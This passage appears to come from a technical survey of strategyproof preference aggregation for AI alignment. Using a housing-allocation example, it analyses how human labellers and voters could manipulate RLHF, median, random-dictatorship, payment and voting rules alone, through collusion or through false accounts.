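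Without a box, the median may not stop a labeller from gaining by exaggerating. In the housing example with two actions, three labellers might have weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1.5, 0.6). The medians are 1 and 0.6, so the mixed action wins with a score of 0.8, against 0.75 for putting residents first. But if the residents' advocate reports (2, 0) instead of (1, 0), the first median rises to 1.5. The scores become 1.05 and 1.125, and the system puts residents first. Under the advocate's true weights, this is a gain of 0.25.

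Even with a box, the guarantee is only approximate, because the developer has to estimate the weights and an error can flip a sign. Let d be the number of features, n the number of comparisons each labeller answers, and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that labeller i can gain at most

constant × κᵢ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

by lying. The factor κᵢ measures how well labeller i's comparisons cover every policy the system could adopt. If all the pairs shown to someone are equally good for people in need, their answers reveal nothing about how they weigh need, and κᵢ is huge. Labellers cannot change κᵢ by lying, since it depends only on which pairs they see, but whoever selects the pairs can.

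The bound on lost welfare has two parts. Compared with the best policy, the average benefit per labeller falls short by at most

constant × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n) × coverage

where coverage now concerns only the best policy. The bound also holds if labellers exaggerate. Any strategy that is always at least as good for a labeller as the alternatives has to keep the sign of every weight, and exaggerating a weight without changing its sign only makes an accidental flip less likely.

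The first part shrinks as more labellers join, because it comes from using the median instead of the average. The second grows in proportion to the number of labellers, k, so with ten times as many labellers, each must answer about a hundred times as many comparisons to keep it constant. The method suits a small panel of patient stakeholders, but not a crowd like the Moral Machine's, whose members made about 14 comparisons each.

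To guarantee convergence to the best policy, the first part also needs an assumption that the theorem does not state, such as that opinions are spread symmetrically around their average. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive this part from a lemma that the median of the labellers' weights approaches their average as long as extreme weights are rare, but that condition is not enough. Suppose one labeller in nine gives some feature a weight of 9 and the rest give it −1. The average is about 0.11 and the median is −1. Both stay the same as more labellers join in the same proportions, so the method will minimise a feature that should be maximised.

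The preprint extends the same guarantees from single decisions to sequences of decisions. It supports the method with proofs but reports no experiments, and it does not give values for the constants in its bounds, so it is hard to say how many comparisons a real project would need.

### Voting on one decision at a time

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that benefits are weighted sums of known features. But they set aside the problem of estimating preferences and ask which rules would be strategyproof if people reported their weights directly. In their setting, the deployed model faces a stream of queries, each a choice between two options, and picks each option with some probability.

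The impact vector summarises everything the model does in one list of numbers. For each query, the features of the second option are subtracted from those of the first, and the result is multiplied by p − 1/2, where p is the probability that the model picks the first option. The impact vector is the average of these products over all queries. A person's benefit is the sum of their weights multiplied by the matching entries of this vector, so a model that always tosses a coin gives everyone a benefit of zero.

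Suppose the only query is the choice between the mixed action and putting residents first. The features of the mixed action minus those of putting residents first are (−1/4, 1/2). A model that always picks the mixed action has half of that difference as its impact vector, (−1/8, 1/4). Compared with a coin toss, the residents' advocate loses 1/8 and the needs advocate gains 1/4.

A model's parameters affect people's benefits in complicated ways, but its impact vector affects them linearly. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the impact vectors a model can reach fill a convex shape with flat sides, and that each point inside it corresponds to one setting of the parameters, apart from differences that no query would reveal. A developer can therefore choose the impact vector first and then find the parameters that produce it.

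It follows that under a strategyproof rule, each participant in effect faces a menu of model behaviours that depends only on what the others report, and an honest report always gets them the item they like best. Maximising total benefit is not strategyproof in the housing example. The residents' advocate can get either action by sending the right report, so both are on the menu, but an honest report gets them the one they like less.

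Voting by issues passes the test. It holds a separate vote on each query, and a person's weights determine only which of the two options they vote for. The developer may use any rule for combining these votes, as long as an extra vote never hurts the option it supports and a unanimous vote always decides the query. Majority rule qualifies, and different queries can have different rules. A person's total benefit is the sum of their benefits from each query, and on each query they control only their own vote, so they do best by voting honestly every time.

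The argument fails if stakeholders care about the overall pattern of decisions. A stakeholder might be happy for the system to favour residents in any single case, but object if residents get every flat. Separate votes on each case cannot express that preference. Richer features can describe more about each choice, but the argument still requires a stakeholder's total benefit to be the sum of the benefits from each query.

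Random dictatorship is one way to vote by issues. For each query, the system draws a participant at random and decides as that person would. Across many queries, this gives everybody the same expected benefit as drawing one person at the start and following them throughout. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that a single fixed model can reproduce these benefits through its own randomness, without a separate model for each person. In some cases, such as when everyone agrees on every query, a model can only approach these benefits, because matching them exactly would require infinitely large parameters.

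For the housing stakeholders, this removes the main danger of an ordinary random dictatorship, which is a 2 in 9 chance that the fee-based policy governs every case. It instead spreads the influence of the fee's two supporters across individual decisions. The drawback is that the system may treat two applicants with identical circumstances differently.

### Direction, intensity and chance

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof, while Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's answers, becomes strategyproof if labels carry only a direction. The housing example shows why both results are correct.

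The residents' advocate honestly prefers putting residents first. The false weights (1, −1) also favor this option, but raise its advantage from 0.25 to 0.75. In the Bradley-Terry model, stronger preferences produce more consistent answers. If asked about this pair many times, the advocate would pick residents first 56% of the time when honest and 68% of the time when lying. The needs advocate picks residents first 38% of the time.

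Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if each query is as common in training as in use, pooled RLHF affects people's benefits exactly as if the model answered each query by copying a randomly drawn labeller. Here, the model puts residents first 47% of the time if both advocates are honest and 53% if the residents' advocate lies, which raises that advocate's expected benefit from 0.617 to 0.632. Always picking residents first raises it to 0.672. An advocate who exaggerates more always has a higher expected benefit.

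Now suppose that people always pick the option they prefer, however slight the preference. One advocate always chooses to put residents first and the other never does, so the model puts residents first half the time. Exaggerating the strength of a preference doesn't change this result. An advocate could still lie about which option they prefer, but that could only make the model choose that option less often.

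Real labels are somewhere in between. In kidney-allocation choices that Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed, 23% of the comparisons repeated a question the respondent had already seen, and people contradicted themselves on 6.9% of these repeats. Their answers were mostly about direction but left some room for exaggeration.

In the Borda example at the start of this section, labellers could still gain by lying, even though each gave one firm answer per pair, with no intensity. The results differ because the developer uses the scores differently. The Borda example assumed that the system adopts the policy with the highest score. In the setting of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the model instead keeps answering at random in line with the labels. For the three housing policies, this amounts to drawing a pair of policies and a labeller at random, and following that labeller's answer.

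| | A | B | C | Benefit to the liar if the top score wins | Benefit to the liar if the system follows a random answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All nine answer honestly | 11/27 | 12/27 | 4/27 | 6 | 6.74 |
| One supporter of A prefers C to B | 11/27 | 11/27 | 5/27 | 8 | 6.52 |

The last two columns use the same values as before: 10 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C, with a coin toss for ties. When the top score wins, the point B loses changes the result by creating a tie with A. When the system follows a randomly drawn answer, the false answer matters only if it is drawn, and then the liar gets C instead of B.

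Pooled RLHF is therefore strategyproof only if the labels don't record how strongly labellers prefer an answer and the model's answers stay as divided as the labellers' preferences. Training the model hard to produce the highest-scoring output, or setting it to always give its most likely answer, violates the second condition and gives labellers an incentive to lie again.

### Two ways to measure the loss

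Kleine Buening and colleagues put the worst-case loss of a strategyproof method at a factor of at least k. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss of random dictatorship is unbounded, whatever odds the developer gives each participant. The two results are compatible because the first sets only a minimum for the worst-case loss.

How far random dictatorship falls short of the best total depends on whether benefits can be negative. If they cannot, random dictatorship with equal odds always achieves at least 1/k of the best total. Each person has a 1/k chance of being drawn, and then gets at least as much as the best policy would have given them, while nobody else's benefit can reduce the total. If benefits are measured against a coin toss, as Wojtowicz and colleagues do, some people's losses cancel out other people's gains. The best possible total may then be close to zero,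 and even a modest shortfall is very large by comparison.

Suppose the nine stakeholders vote on whether wheelchair users should have priority for step-free flats. If the answer is yes, one stakeholder gains 9 points and the other eight lose 1 point each. If the answer is no, the one loses 9 points and the other eight gain 1 point each. Yes is better, with a total of 1 against −1. But under random dictatorship, the answer is no eight times out of nine, so the average total is −0.78, which is worse than the average of 0 from tossing a coin.

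If each person instead gets 0 points for the answer they like less, the wheelchair user gets 18 points from yes and each of the others gets 2 from no. Yes is then worth 18 in total and no is worth 16, so random dictatorship averages 16.2, or 90% of the best. The people, their preferences and the lottery are the same as before, and the loss is still 1.78 points. The percentage differs only because the zero point moved. A claim that a method achieves some percentage of the best welfare therefore means little unless we know what counts as zero.

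In the example, a small group cares intensely and a large majority mildly disagrees. The proof that the loss is unbounded uses this kind of conflict, which also makes the median differ from the average in the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues. Both methods ignore intensity so that people cannot gain by exaggerating it, which means they also ignore genuine intensity.

How common is this? Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss is small when people's weights are close to the average, and they tested random dictatorship on four sets of real choices. They estimated linear weights for each person and checked how well these predicted choices that they had held back:

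| Choices | People in the check | Comparisons per person | Held-back choices predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kidney allocation | 77 | 480 | 87.8% |
| 412 Food Rescue donations | 19 | 45 | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 200 | 69 | 60.1% |
| Chatbot responses (Community Alignment) | 2,387 | 57 | 74.5% |

Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best total in all four datasets. The loss was smaller where the average majority was larger. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features were good but differed over how much they mattered. In the other two, they also disagreed about whether features were good or bad.

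The food result is encouraging for the housing case because real stakeholders were deciding how to share something scarce, though there were only 19 of them. The Moral Machine result deserves little weight, since guessing would predict 50% of the choices. Models with squared features or interactions predicted those choices even less well, probably because there were too few answers per person. None of the respondents had a reason to lie to this system, so the tests show how much accuracy would be lost to strategyproofness if people were honest, but not how people would behave if their answers decided the policy.

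Some individuals can be seriously harmed even when the average loss is limited. Random dictatorship, pooled RLHF and even the policy that maximised total benefit each left some chatbot annotators worse off than a coin toss would have.

### Paying labellers, or trusting some more than others

A developer can also keep the policy-learning rule and change what labellers gain from lying. Haoran Sun et al. and Chanwoo Park et al. proposed payment schemes for this in 2024. Kleine Buening et al. note that such schemes often extend the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which each participant pays for the loss their report causes everyone else.

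In the housing example, if the residents' advocate lies and the system puts residents first, the needs advocate loses 0.5. The residents' advocate must therefore pay 0.5, and is left with 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Honesty would have brought 0.5 with no payment, because the needs advocate wanted the mixed action anyway, so the residents' advocate no longer gains by lying.

This works only if people's benefits can be expressed in money and they can pay. It suits companies bidding for influence over a commercial model better than it suits applicants for public housing, since those in greatest need may have no money to pay. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, and their median method doesn't use them.

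Shugang Hao and Lingjie Duan proposed a scheme without payments in 2024, which gives more weight to labellers whose answers prove accurate. In a fuller version, Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider workers who report facts such as traffic congestion. In each round, workers state how likely they think it is that one of two answers is correct. The platform averages these reports according to the workers' current weights and trains the model on the result. Later it learns the truth, for example from road sensors, and multiplies each worker's weight by

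1 − α × (average squared error)

where α is a small number that sets how fast weights change.

Whether honesty earns a worker the most weight depends on the exact formula. Suppose a worker believes that a road is congested with probability 0.6. Under a careless rule that Hao and Duan give as an example, a worker gets a weight of 1 if the report is within 0.2 of the truth (which is 0 or 1), 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and nothing otherwise. An honest report of 0.6 then earns an expected weight of 0.3, while a report of 0.8 earns 0.6. If the weights are based on squared error instead, an honest 0.6 has an expected error of 0.24, against 0.28 for a report of 0.8 and 0.40 for a report of 1. Whatever the worker believes, an honest report has the smallest expected squared error and so earns the largest expected weight.

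Hao and Duan prove that several familiar alternatives fail. Workers can gain weight by following the majority if the platform never learns the truth and judges them by how well they match the consensus. Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, uses the truth but shrinks weights exponentially with the error, which rewards exaggeration. Taking the median of the reports ignores workers' past accuracy, so its error stays above that of the best worker however long the process runs.

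Under their own rule, the total squared error over T rounds with N workers exceeds that of the best single worker by at most 3√(T × ln N / 2). For nine workers, this bound is 0.31 per round after 100 rounds and 0.03 after 10,000. Because the error in a round can never exceed 1, 0.31 is large, and the guarantee becomes useful only after many rounds. In their experiments, the most accurate worker gained more than 90% of the influence when all workers reported in every round.

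The scheme relies on two assumptions that limit its use for a vote on AI policies. The first is that workers care only about their own weight or pay, but a stakeholder who wants policy A would give up future influence to get it adopted today. The second is that the platform can later check reports against the truth. Road sensors can show whether a street was congested, but nothing comparable can settle whether need should count for more than length of residence. If the housing operator picked some standard of accuracy anyway, the stakeholder who came closest to it would gradually gain almost all the influence, and the operator's choice of standard would decide the policy.

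## Collusion among voters

Stakeholders who talk to each other can change several ballots at once, and some strategyproof rules fail against a pair.

### One liar fails, two succeed

Suppose the housing vote uses the Borda count and ties go to B. If only one supporter of A moves B to last place, A and B tie and B wins, but if two do, A wins by 11 points to 10. The two don't have to trust each other to keep the deal, because if either voted honestly, the tie would return and B would win.

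B's supporters can retaliate by moving A to last place. Each row of this table adds one dishonest ballot:

| A's supporters who put B last | B's supporters who put A last | A | B | C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 11 | 12 | 4 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 5 | B |
| 2 | 0 | 11 | 10 | 6 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 7 | B |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 8 | A |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | B |
| 4 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 10 | C |

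After five dishonest ballots, B survives only on the tie-break, and a sixth elects the fee-based policy. If the camps could watch the ballots come in, A's last honest supporter would vote honestly to avoid that result. With sealed ballots, each camp has to guess how many dishonest ballots the other will cast.

A rule is group strategyproof if no set of voters can gain by misreporting together. Let S be a set of voters, P_S their true rankings, P′_S any false ones, and Q everyone else's ballots. The definition has two forms:

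- Weak form: it never happens that every member of S likes f(P′_S, Q) better than f(P_S, Q).
- Strong form: it never happens that at least one member of S likes f(P′_S, Q) better and no member likes it less.

Without a qualifier, the term means the weak form, as it does in *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability* (2023), a paper on matching markets. The two forms agree in the housing vote because nobody there is indifferent between two policies. They differ when a voter who is indifferent between A and B helps A's supporters as a favour, which is a manipulation only under the strong form. Neither form covers a voter who takes a bribe to help bring about a result they like less.

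*Manipulable outcomes within the class of scoring voting rules* (Diss and Tsvelikhovskiy, 2020) defines coalitional manipulation as any case in which a group misrepresents its votes to get an outcome that all its members prefer to the honest one. The definition does not require an agreement. Two of A's supporters who have never met might each put B last because they read the same newspaper column. Their ballots would look the same as those of two colluders. A group strategyproof rule stops both pairs, whereas a ban on secret agreements would stop only the colluders, and the organisers would need evidence from outside the ballots to enforce it. A's four supporters also form a bloc when they all honestly rank A first, and no rule should prevent that.

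Manipulation also depends on whether the voters who could change a result would want to. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) distinguishes coalitional manipulation from the margin of victory, which is the smallest number of voters who could change the winner by voting differently, whatever their preferences. The margin of victory in the housing vote is one, because a single supporter of B could elect A by 12 to 11 by swapping A and B on their ballot. None of B's supporters wants that, so a manipulation that benefits the voters involved takes two people, but a clerical error on one ballot could change the result.

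### Deals under strategyproof rules

Voting by issues, which decides each question separately, is strategyproof when people's benefits from the questions simply add up. It is open to vote trading all the same. Suppose three stakeholders vote on two measures, X and Y, and a rejected measure is worth 0 to everyone:

| | Value of X | Value of Y | Benefit if both fail | Benefit if both pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
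| First voter | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Second voter | −1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Third voter | −3 | −3 | 0 | −6 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

If all three vote honestly, a majority rejects each measure. But if the first voter agrees to support Y in exchange for the second's support for X, both pass. Those two voters gain 2 each, the third loses 6, and total welfare falls by 2.

Trading can also raise welfare. If the third voter disliked each measure by only 1, both would still fail in an honest vote, although each is worth 1 in total. The same trade would then pass both and raise total welfare by 2. Separate majority votes don't measure how strongly people feel, and trading lets people give up a vote they care little about for one they care about a lot. Whether a trade does harm depends on how much the people outside it lose. If people voted separately on each of the 95 ideas in the public constitution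 from Collective Constitutional AI, they could trade votes across 4,465 pairs of ideas.

Labellers could strike the same bargain. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that as labellers' answers become more consistent, pooled RLHF converges exponentially to the strategyproof rule under which the model answers each query as a randomly drawn labeller would. Suppose the three voters are the labellers, and they answer queries on whether to adopt X and whether to adopt Y. If all are honest, the model adopts each measure a third of the time, and the first two labellers get 0.67 each on average. If the first two trade votes, the model adopts each measure two thirds of the time, and they get 1.33 each, while the third labeller's average falls from −2 to −4. Pairs of labellers can therefore manipulate this kind of training even when no labeller can gain by lying alone.

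The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges people for the loss their reports cause others, is no safer from collusion. Suppose two stakeholders value policy X at 5 each, three others value policy Y at 10 each, and each group values the other's policy at zero. If everyone reports honestly, Y wins by 30 to 10.

- One of X's supporters reports 100 instead of 5. X wins by 105 to 30. Without this report the others would have had Y, worth 30 to them, instead of X, worth 5, so the liar pays 25 for a gain of 5.
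- Both of X's supporters report 100. X wins by 200 to 30. Without either one of the reports, X would still win by 100 to 30, so neither report changes the result by itself and neither supporter pays anything. Each gains 5, and the true total falls from 30 to 10.

A cap on reports only sometimes prevents collusion from succeeding. If nobody may report more than 10, the two colluders can report at most 20 in total, and they lose. But if X is worth only 1 to each of its two supporters and Y only 3 to each of the other three, the colluders win by each reporting 10. Nobody pays, because either colluder's report alone would beat Y by 10 to 9.

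In both the vote trade and the payment scheme, the colluders have no selfish reason to keep their promises. The first voter in the trade gains the most by letting the second vote for X and then voting against Y, for a gain of 3 instead of 2. In the payment scheme, a colluder who breaks the deal and reports 5 still gets X for free and leaves the partner with a bill for 25. Colluders have no selfish reason to keep any deal under a strategyproof rule, because a false report never beats an honest one, even when the others keep their side of the bargain. The Borda deal was different because it worked only if every member lied.

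Strategyproofness makes collusion harder, even under a rule that groups can manipulate, because colluders need to trust each other, expect to deal with each other again, or be able to see each other's ballots.

### Medians, on a line and off it

The median rule for options on a line resists collusion by groups of any size. The five stakeholders' ideal shares of reserved flats are 10%, 20%, 40%, 70% and 90%, so the median is 40%. If a coalition moves the result above 40%, it must include at least one of the three people with ideals of 40% or less, because the median could not exceed 40% if all three reported honestly. That person is worse off. The same argument applies to a move below 40%. Every coalition that changes the result includes someone who ends up worse off, so the median rule is group strategyproof in both the strong and weak forms.

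With the housing policies in the order A, B, C, the median favourite is B. The supporters of A and of C would all like to move the outcome away from B, but in opposite directions, so they cannot agree on a replacement.

This protection does not extend to policies with several numbers. Suppose three groups each want an entire block of flats for themselves. A policy is a list of three shares, and the groups' favourites are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). For each share, two of the three reports are 0, so the coordinate-by-coordinate median is (0, 0, 0) and nobody gets any flats. If all three groups instead report (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), that becomes the result. Each group's straight-line distance from its favourite falls from 1 to 0.82, so all three gain.

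That agreement is more a sensible compromise than an attack. But the same weakness lets two groups exclude the third. If the first two both report (1/2, 1/2, 0), that is the median whatever the third group reports. The median's distance from each of their favourites falls to 0.71, while its distance from the third group's favourite rises from 1 to 1.22.

*Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) covers groups that choose the two endpoints of an interval, such as a permitted range for the share of reserved flats. No rule for this task can be efficient, treat people equally and be group strategyproof all at once. The only group strategyproof rules are a one-sided family and a nearly dictatorial one.

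Random dictatorship permits compromises too. Suppose only two people vote, a supporter of A and a supporter of C, and each values their favourite at 10, B at 6 and the remaining policy at 0. If both vote honestly, each gets 5 on average. If both name B, each gets 6 for certain, and no one else is affected.

The bargain also works among all nine housing voters. Give B's supporters values of 10 for B, 6 for A and 0 for C, and let one supporter of A and one supporter of C agree to name B:

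| | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | A's supporters | B's supporters | C's supporters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All nine are honest | 4/9 | 3/9 | 2/9 | 6.44 | 6.00 | 4.22 |
| The two both name B | 3/9 | 5/9 | 1/9 | 6.67 | 7.56 | 4.44 |

All nine people are better off on average, and the chance of the fee-based policy falls by half. A voter who ranked B last could have lost from the deal, but none of the nine did so. A rule that blocked every joint misreport would block this one too, so group strategyproofness is not always worth having. The two voters also have an incentive to break the deal. If the supporter of C keeps the promise, the supporter of A gets 7.11 by naming A and 6.67 by naming B.

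### When protection from individuals is enough

For some kinds of preferences, every strategyproof rule is also group strategyproof. *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (Barberà, Berga and Moreno, 2010) gives conditions on the set of possible preferences that guarantee this, and partly answers whether those conditions are necessary. Single-peaked preferences on a line are the standard example.

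*On the relation between Preference Reversal and Strategy-Proofness* (2021) cites a corollary from Barberà, Berga and Moreno showing that the two properties coincide for any rule with at most three possible outcomes. The housing vote has three policies, so any strategyproof rule for it that doesn't use chance is also safe against manipulation by groups.

The equivalence does not extend beyond three possible outcomes. It failed in the vote trade, which had four (neither measure, X alone, Y alone, or both). It also fails for random dictatorship, even with only three policies, because the outcomes are lotteries over those policies, and there are more than three such lotteries.

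*On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses* (2026) proves that, for rules that give each person a separate item, such as a flat, the strong form is equivalent to strategyproofness plus "welfare non-bossiness". Welfare non-bossiness means that if a person changes their report and their own benefit stays the same, so does everyone else's. For a similar setting, *Local Priority Mechanisms* (2023) shows that if no individual or pair can manipulate the rule, no larger group can.

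That test can help with the rule that hands out the flats, but not with a vote on a common policy, such as the vote that chooses that rule. When nobody is indifferent between outcomes, a voter's benefit stays the same only if the outcome does, so every voting rule automatically meets the non-bossiness condition. Voting by issues would therefore pass the whole test and still be open to vote trading.

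### Averaging, and a majority that exaggerates

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) study how a minority fares when a system averages people's weights, as the Moral Machine system did. They first assume that everyone is honest, then that both sides are strategic.

The model has two groups, and everyone within a group wants the same thing. The minority is a share α of the population. Each group reports a direction in the space of features, as a preference vector of length 1, and the system follows the direction of the weighted average. The difference between the features of a dilemma's two outcomes is equally likely to point in any direction, so two vectors disagree on a share of dilemmas equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees.

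Even when everybody is honest, the minority wins less than its share of the disputes. Its share of wins is the angle between the average and the majority's vector, divided by the angle between the two groups. For a minority of 40%, that gives:

| Angle between the groups | Disputes the minority wins |
| --- | --- |
| 60° | 39% |
| 90° | 37% |
| 120° | 34% |
| 150° | 26% |
| 170° | 11% |

The minority therefore loses the most influence when it disagrees most with the majority, which is when it needs protection most.

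The result is worse if the groups are strategic. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always find a report that makes the average equal its own true vector, whatever the minority reports. The minority can pull the average away from the majority's reported vector by at most sin⁻¹(α/(1 − α)), which is about 42 degrees for a 40% minority (α = 0.4). The majority can cancel this pull by exaggerating in the opposite direction.

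For example, suppose the majority truly wants direction (1, 0) and the minority (0, 1). The majority reports (0.745, −0.667), as if it opposed what the minority wants. The weighted average is 0.6 × (0.745, −0.667) + 0.4 × (0, 1), or about (0.447, 0), which points exactly in the majority's true direction. The minority's share of the disputes falls from 37% to zero. The minority can't counter this, because in this case its honest report is already its best reply.

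Feffer and colleagues prove that this happens in every pure equilibrium, meaning any pair of non-random reports that neither group can improve on by changing its own. The majority then wins every dispute. A pure equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is less than 180 degrees minus the minority's maximum pull. For a 40% minority, that limit is about 138 degrees. Above the limit, at least one group always has a reason to change its report, and the model does not predict where they will settle.

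The model treats each group as a single player, which looks like an assumption of perfect collusion. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that no collusion is needed, because if a group failed to get the best result available to it, at least one member would be failing to maximise their own benefit, which a rational person would not do. This reasoning is wrong in general. In an honest Borda vote with ties going to B, the four supporters of A, who share the same interests, could get a better result by changing their votes together, but none of them can improve it alone.

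Their conclusion still holds for averaging, but for a different reason, because one person acting alone can always move the result a little. If six people want (1, 0), four want (0, 1), and all of them report honestly, the average points 33.7 degrees away from the majority's direction. One member of the majority can reduce this angle to 29.7 degrees alone by exaggerating.

The argument also extends to equilibria among individuals in the two-dimensional model. People who cannot bring the average to their own direction do best by reporting a vector at right angles to the resulting average. If the average matched neither group's direction, everybody would report such a vector, and the average would be at right angles to itself, which is impossible. If it matched the minority's direction, the whole majority would report vectors at right angles to it, and the minority would be too small to cancel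 their effect. The average in any equilibrium must therefore point in the majority's direction.

The majority would find this harder without talking. Suppose all six members see the honest average and each chooses the best reply to it at the same time. Together they overshoot, and the average ends up about 22 degrees past their own direction. They would need several rounds of feedback, or a short conversation, to correct this. Releasing interim results would therefore help an uncoordinated majority do what a coordinated one could do at once, so rules against secret agreements cannot protect a minority under averaging.

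The model is deliberately simple. Real groups disagree internally, and the Moral Machine system estimated weights from a few answers per person instead of asking for a vector. Feffer and colleagues expect the problems to persist in messier settings, but do not measure them there.

Feffer and colleagues also consider replacing the average. In their two-group setting, a coordinate-by-coordinate median removes the incentive to exaggerate, but more than half the reports are identical, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Random dictatorship, which lets one randomly drawn person decide, gives a 40% minority 40% of the decisions on average. Feffer and colleagues report the objection that a decision as serious as the ethics of self-driving cars should not depend on one person chosen this way. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) tries to bring proportional influence into the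 training of language models without asking which group each evaluator belongs to.

### How many colluders it takes

Two voters out of nine could change the housing result, but two out of 10,000 rarely could. *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators* (Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2007) finds that the size at which a coalition becomes likely to change the result is near the square root of the number of honest voters. The finding covers rules that give points for places on a ballot, including the Borda count and plurality, with a fixed number of options.

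If N people vote independently, random differences in their votes typically produce a gap between two equally popular options that is proportional to √N. A coalition can change that gap by an amount proportional to its size, so it can usually close the gap if it is much larger than √N, but almost never if it is much smaller.

Take 10,000 people who vote independently, with all six rankings of the housing policies equally likely. The typical gap between A and B (its standard deviation) is 141 Borda points. Now add a coalition whose members all rank A, B, C, and look only at whether A gets more points than B:

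| Coalition size | A beats B if the coalition is honest | A beats B only if the coalition puts B last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50.3% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 52.8% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 76.0% | 16.1% |
| 300 | 98.3% | 1.7% |

With 10,000 voters, lying together matters most for a coalition of about 100, the square root of the number of voters. A much smaller coalition is too weak to change the result, and a much larger one usually makes A beat B by voting honestly.

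In the example, the honest voters as a group have no favourite, which makes the vote as vulnerable as possible. If B instead gets 0.05 points more than A from the average voter, its expected lead is 500 points, far more than 100 colluders can remove at one point each. Procaccia and Rosenschein prove a general version of this for coalitions that are much larger than √N but still a vanishing share of the electorate. Such a coalition can almost always choose the winner from the options that tie for the highest expected score, but can almost never elect any other option. To choose the winner, its members must coordinate so that they all rank the target first and spread their last-place rankings across its rivals.

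Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, extend the result to a much wider class of rules, in which each ballot contributes a list of scores and only the order of the totals determines the winner. They know of no commonly studied rule outside this class. If a coalition in a group of n voters grows no faster than nᵖ, where p is less than 1/2, the chance that it can manipulate a random vote is at most proportional to n raised to the power p − 1/2.

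*A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) proves that, among n voters, the chance of success for a coalition of c√n people rises smoothly from zero to one as c grows. Its formula for a coalition size that makes it nearly certain the coalition can elect anyone it likes is very cautious. With three equally likely winners and all rankings equally likely, a 90% guarantee requires more than 380√n colluders. In a vote of 10,000 people that is more than 38,000, so the guarantee can apply only to electorates well over 100,000.

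In Xia's later work, the chance that some coalition of at most B of the n voters can manipulate the result is proportional to B/√n until it levels off, for many common rules. Before then, each additional colluder adds about the same amount to the chance. Electing the option that would otherwise come last is much harder. Under the Borda count with three options, the chance of doing this is proportional to (B/√n)², so a coalition a tenth as large has a hundredth of the chance.

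Whether the Borda count resists coalitions better than other rules depends on the measure. Slinko finds in *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances* that, in large electorates, the chance that a coalition of any size can manipulate the result tends to about 1/2 for the Borda count, 7/24 for plurality and 3/16 for the Copeland rule, which elects the option with the best record in head-to-head votes. But Pritchard and Slinko find in *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition* that, among rules that give points for places, the smallest coalition that can manipulate the result is, on average, largest under the Borda count when there are three or four options, so manipulation may take more people even though it is often possible.

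All the square-root results assume in some form that honest voters decide independently, but real votes can be closer or more lopsided than independence implies. A panel recruited to have equal numbers from two opposing camps will produce closer results than independent draws would, so fewer colluders may be enough. Xia also models a worst case in which an adversary may alter a fixed share of the ballots before the coalition acts. The chance of a successful manipulation then no longer shrinks as the number of voters grows, however small that share is.

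Collusion can be much easier to arrange when voters follow common advice. Suppose each of 100 local organisations tells 100 of the 10,000 voters how to rank the housing policies, and all the voters obey. The vote then has only 100 independent decisions, and the square root of 100 is 10, so an agreement among about ten organisations would be as powerful as one among about 100 independent voters.

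## False identities and bought votes

An organisation that tells voters how to rank the housing policies must persuade 100 people to control 100 ballots, but someone with 100 accounts can cast that many alone. The theorems about voting rules assume that every ballot comes from a different person who casts it freely. False accounts and bribes both violate that assumption.

### Extra accounts in the housing vote

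Suppose the housing vote takes place on a website that does not check who is voting, and the two supporters of C, the fee-based policy, open extra accounts. Under plurality, A has four votes, B three and C two. Two extra votes tie C with A, and a third elects C by five to four. Other rules hold out longer:

| Rule | Result if all nine vote once | Extra accounts that C's supporters need |
| --- | --- | --- |
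| Plurality | A wins | 3 |
| Borda count | B wins | 6 |
| Median rule, in the order A, B, C | B wins | 6 |
| Random dictatorship | C has a 22% chance | Every account helps, and three raise the chance to 42% |

Under the Borda count, the six false ballots have to split their second places evenly between A and B, and C then wins by 16 points to 15 and 14. A strategyproof rule, such as the median rule or random dictatorship, gives voters no reason to misreport their preferences but may still reward them for voting more than once.

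### Why a safe rule cannot count votes

A rule is false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by casting additional ballots under other identities, whatever those ballots say. It satisfies participation if nobody ever gains by staying away. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, calls a rule with both properties anonymity-proof, and found every such rule that treats the options alike. They all work like this:

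1. With some fixed probability k, ignore the ballots and pick an option at random.
2. Otherwise, draw two options at random. If every ballot prefers the same one, adopt it. If not, toss a fair coin between them.

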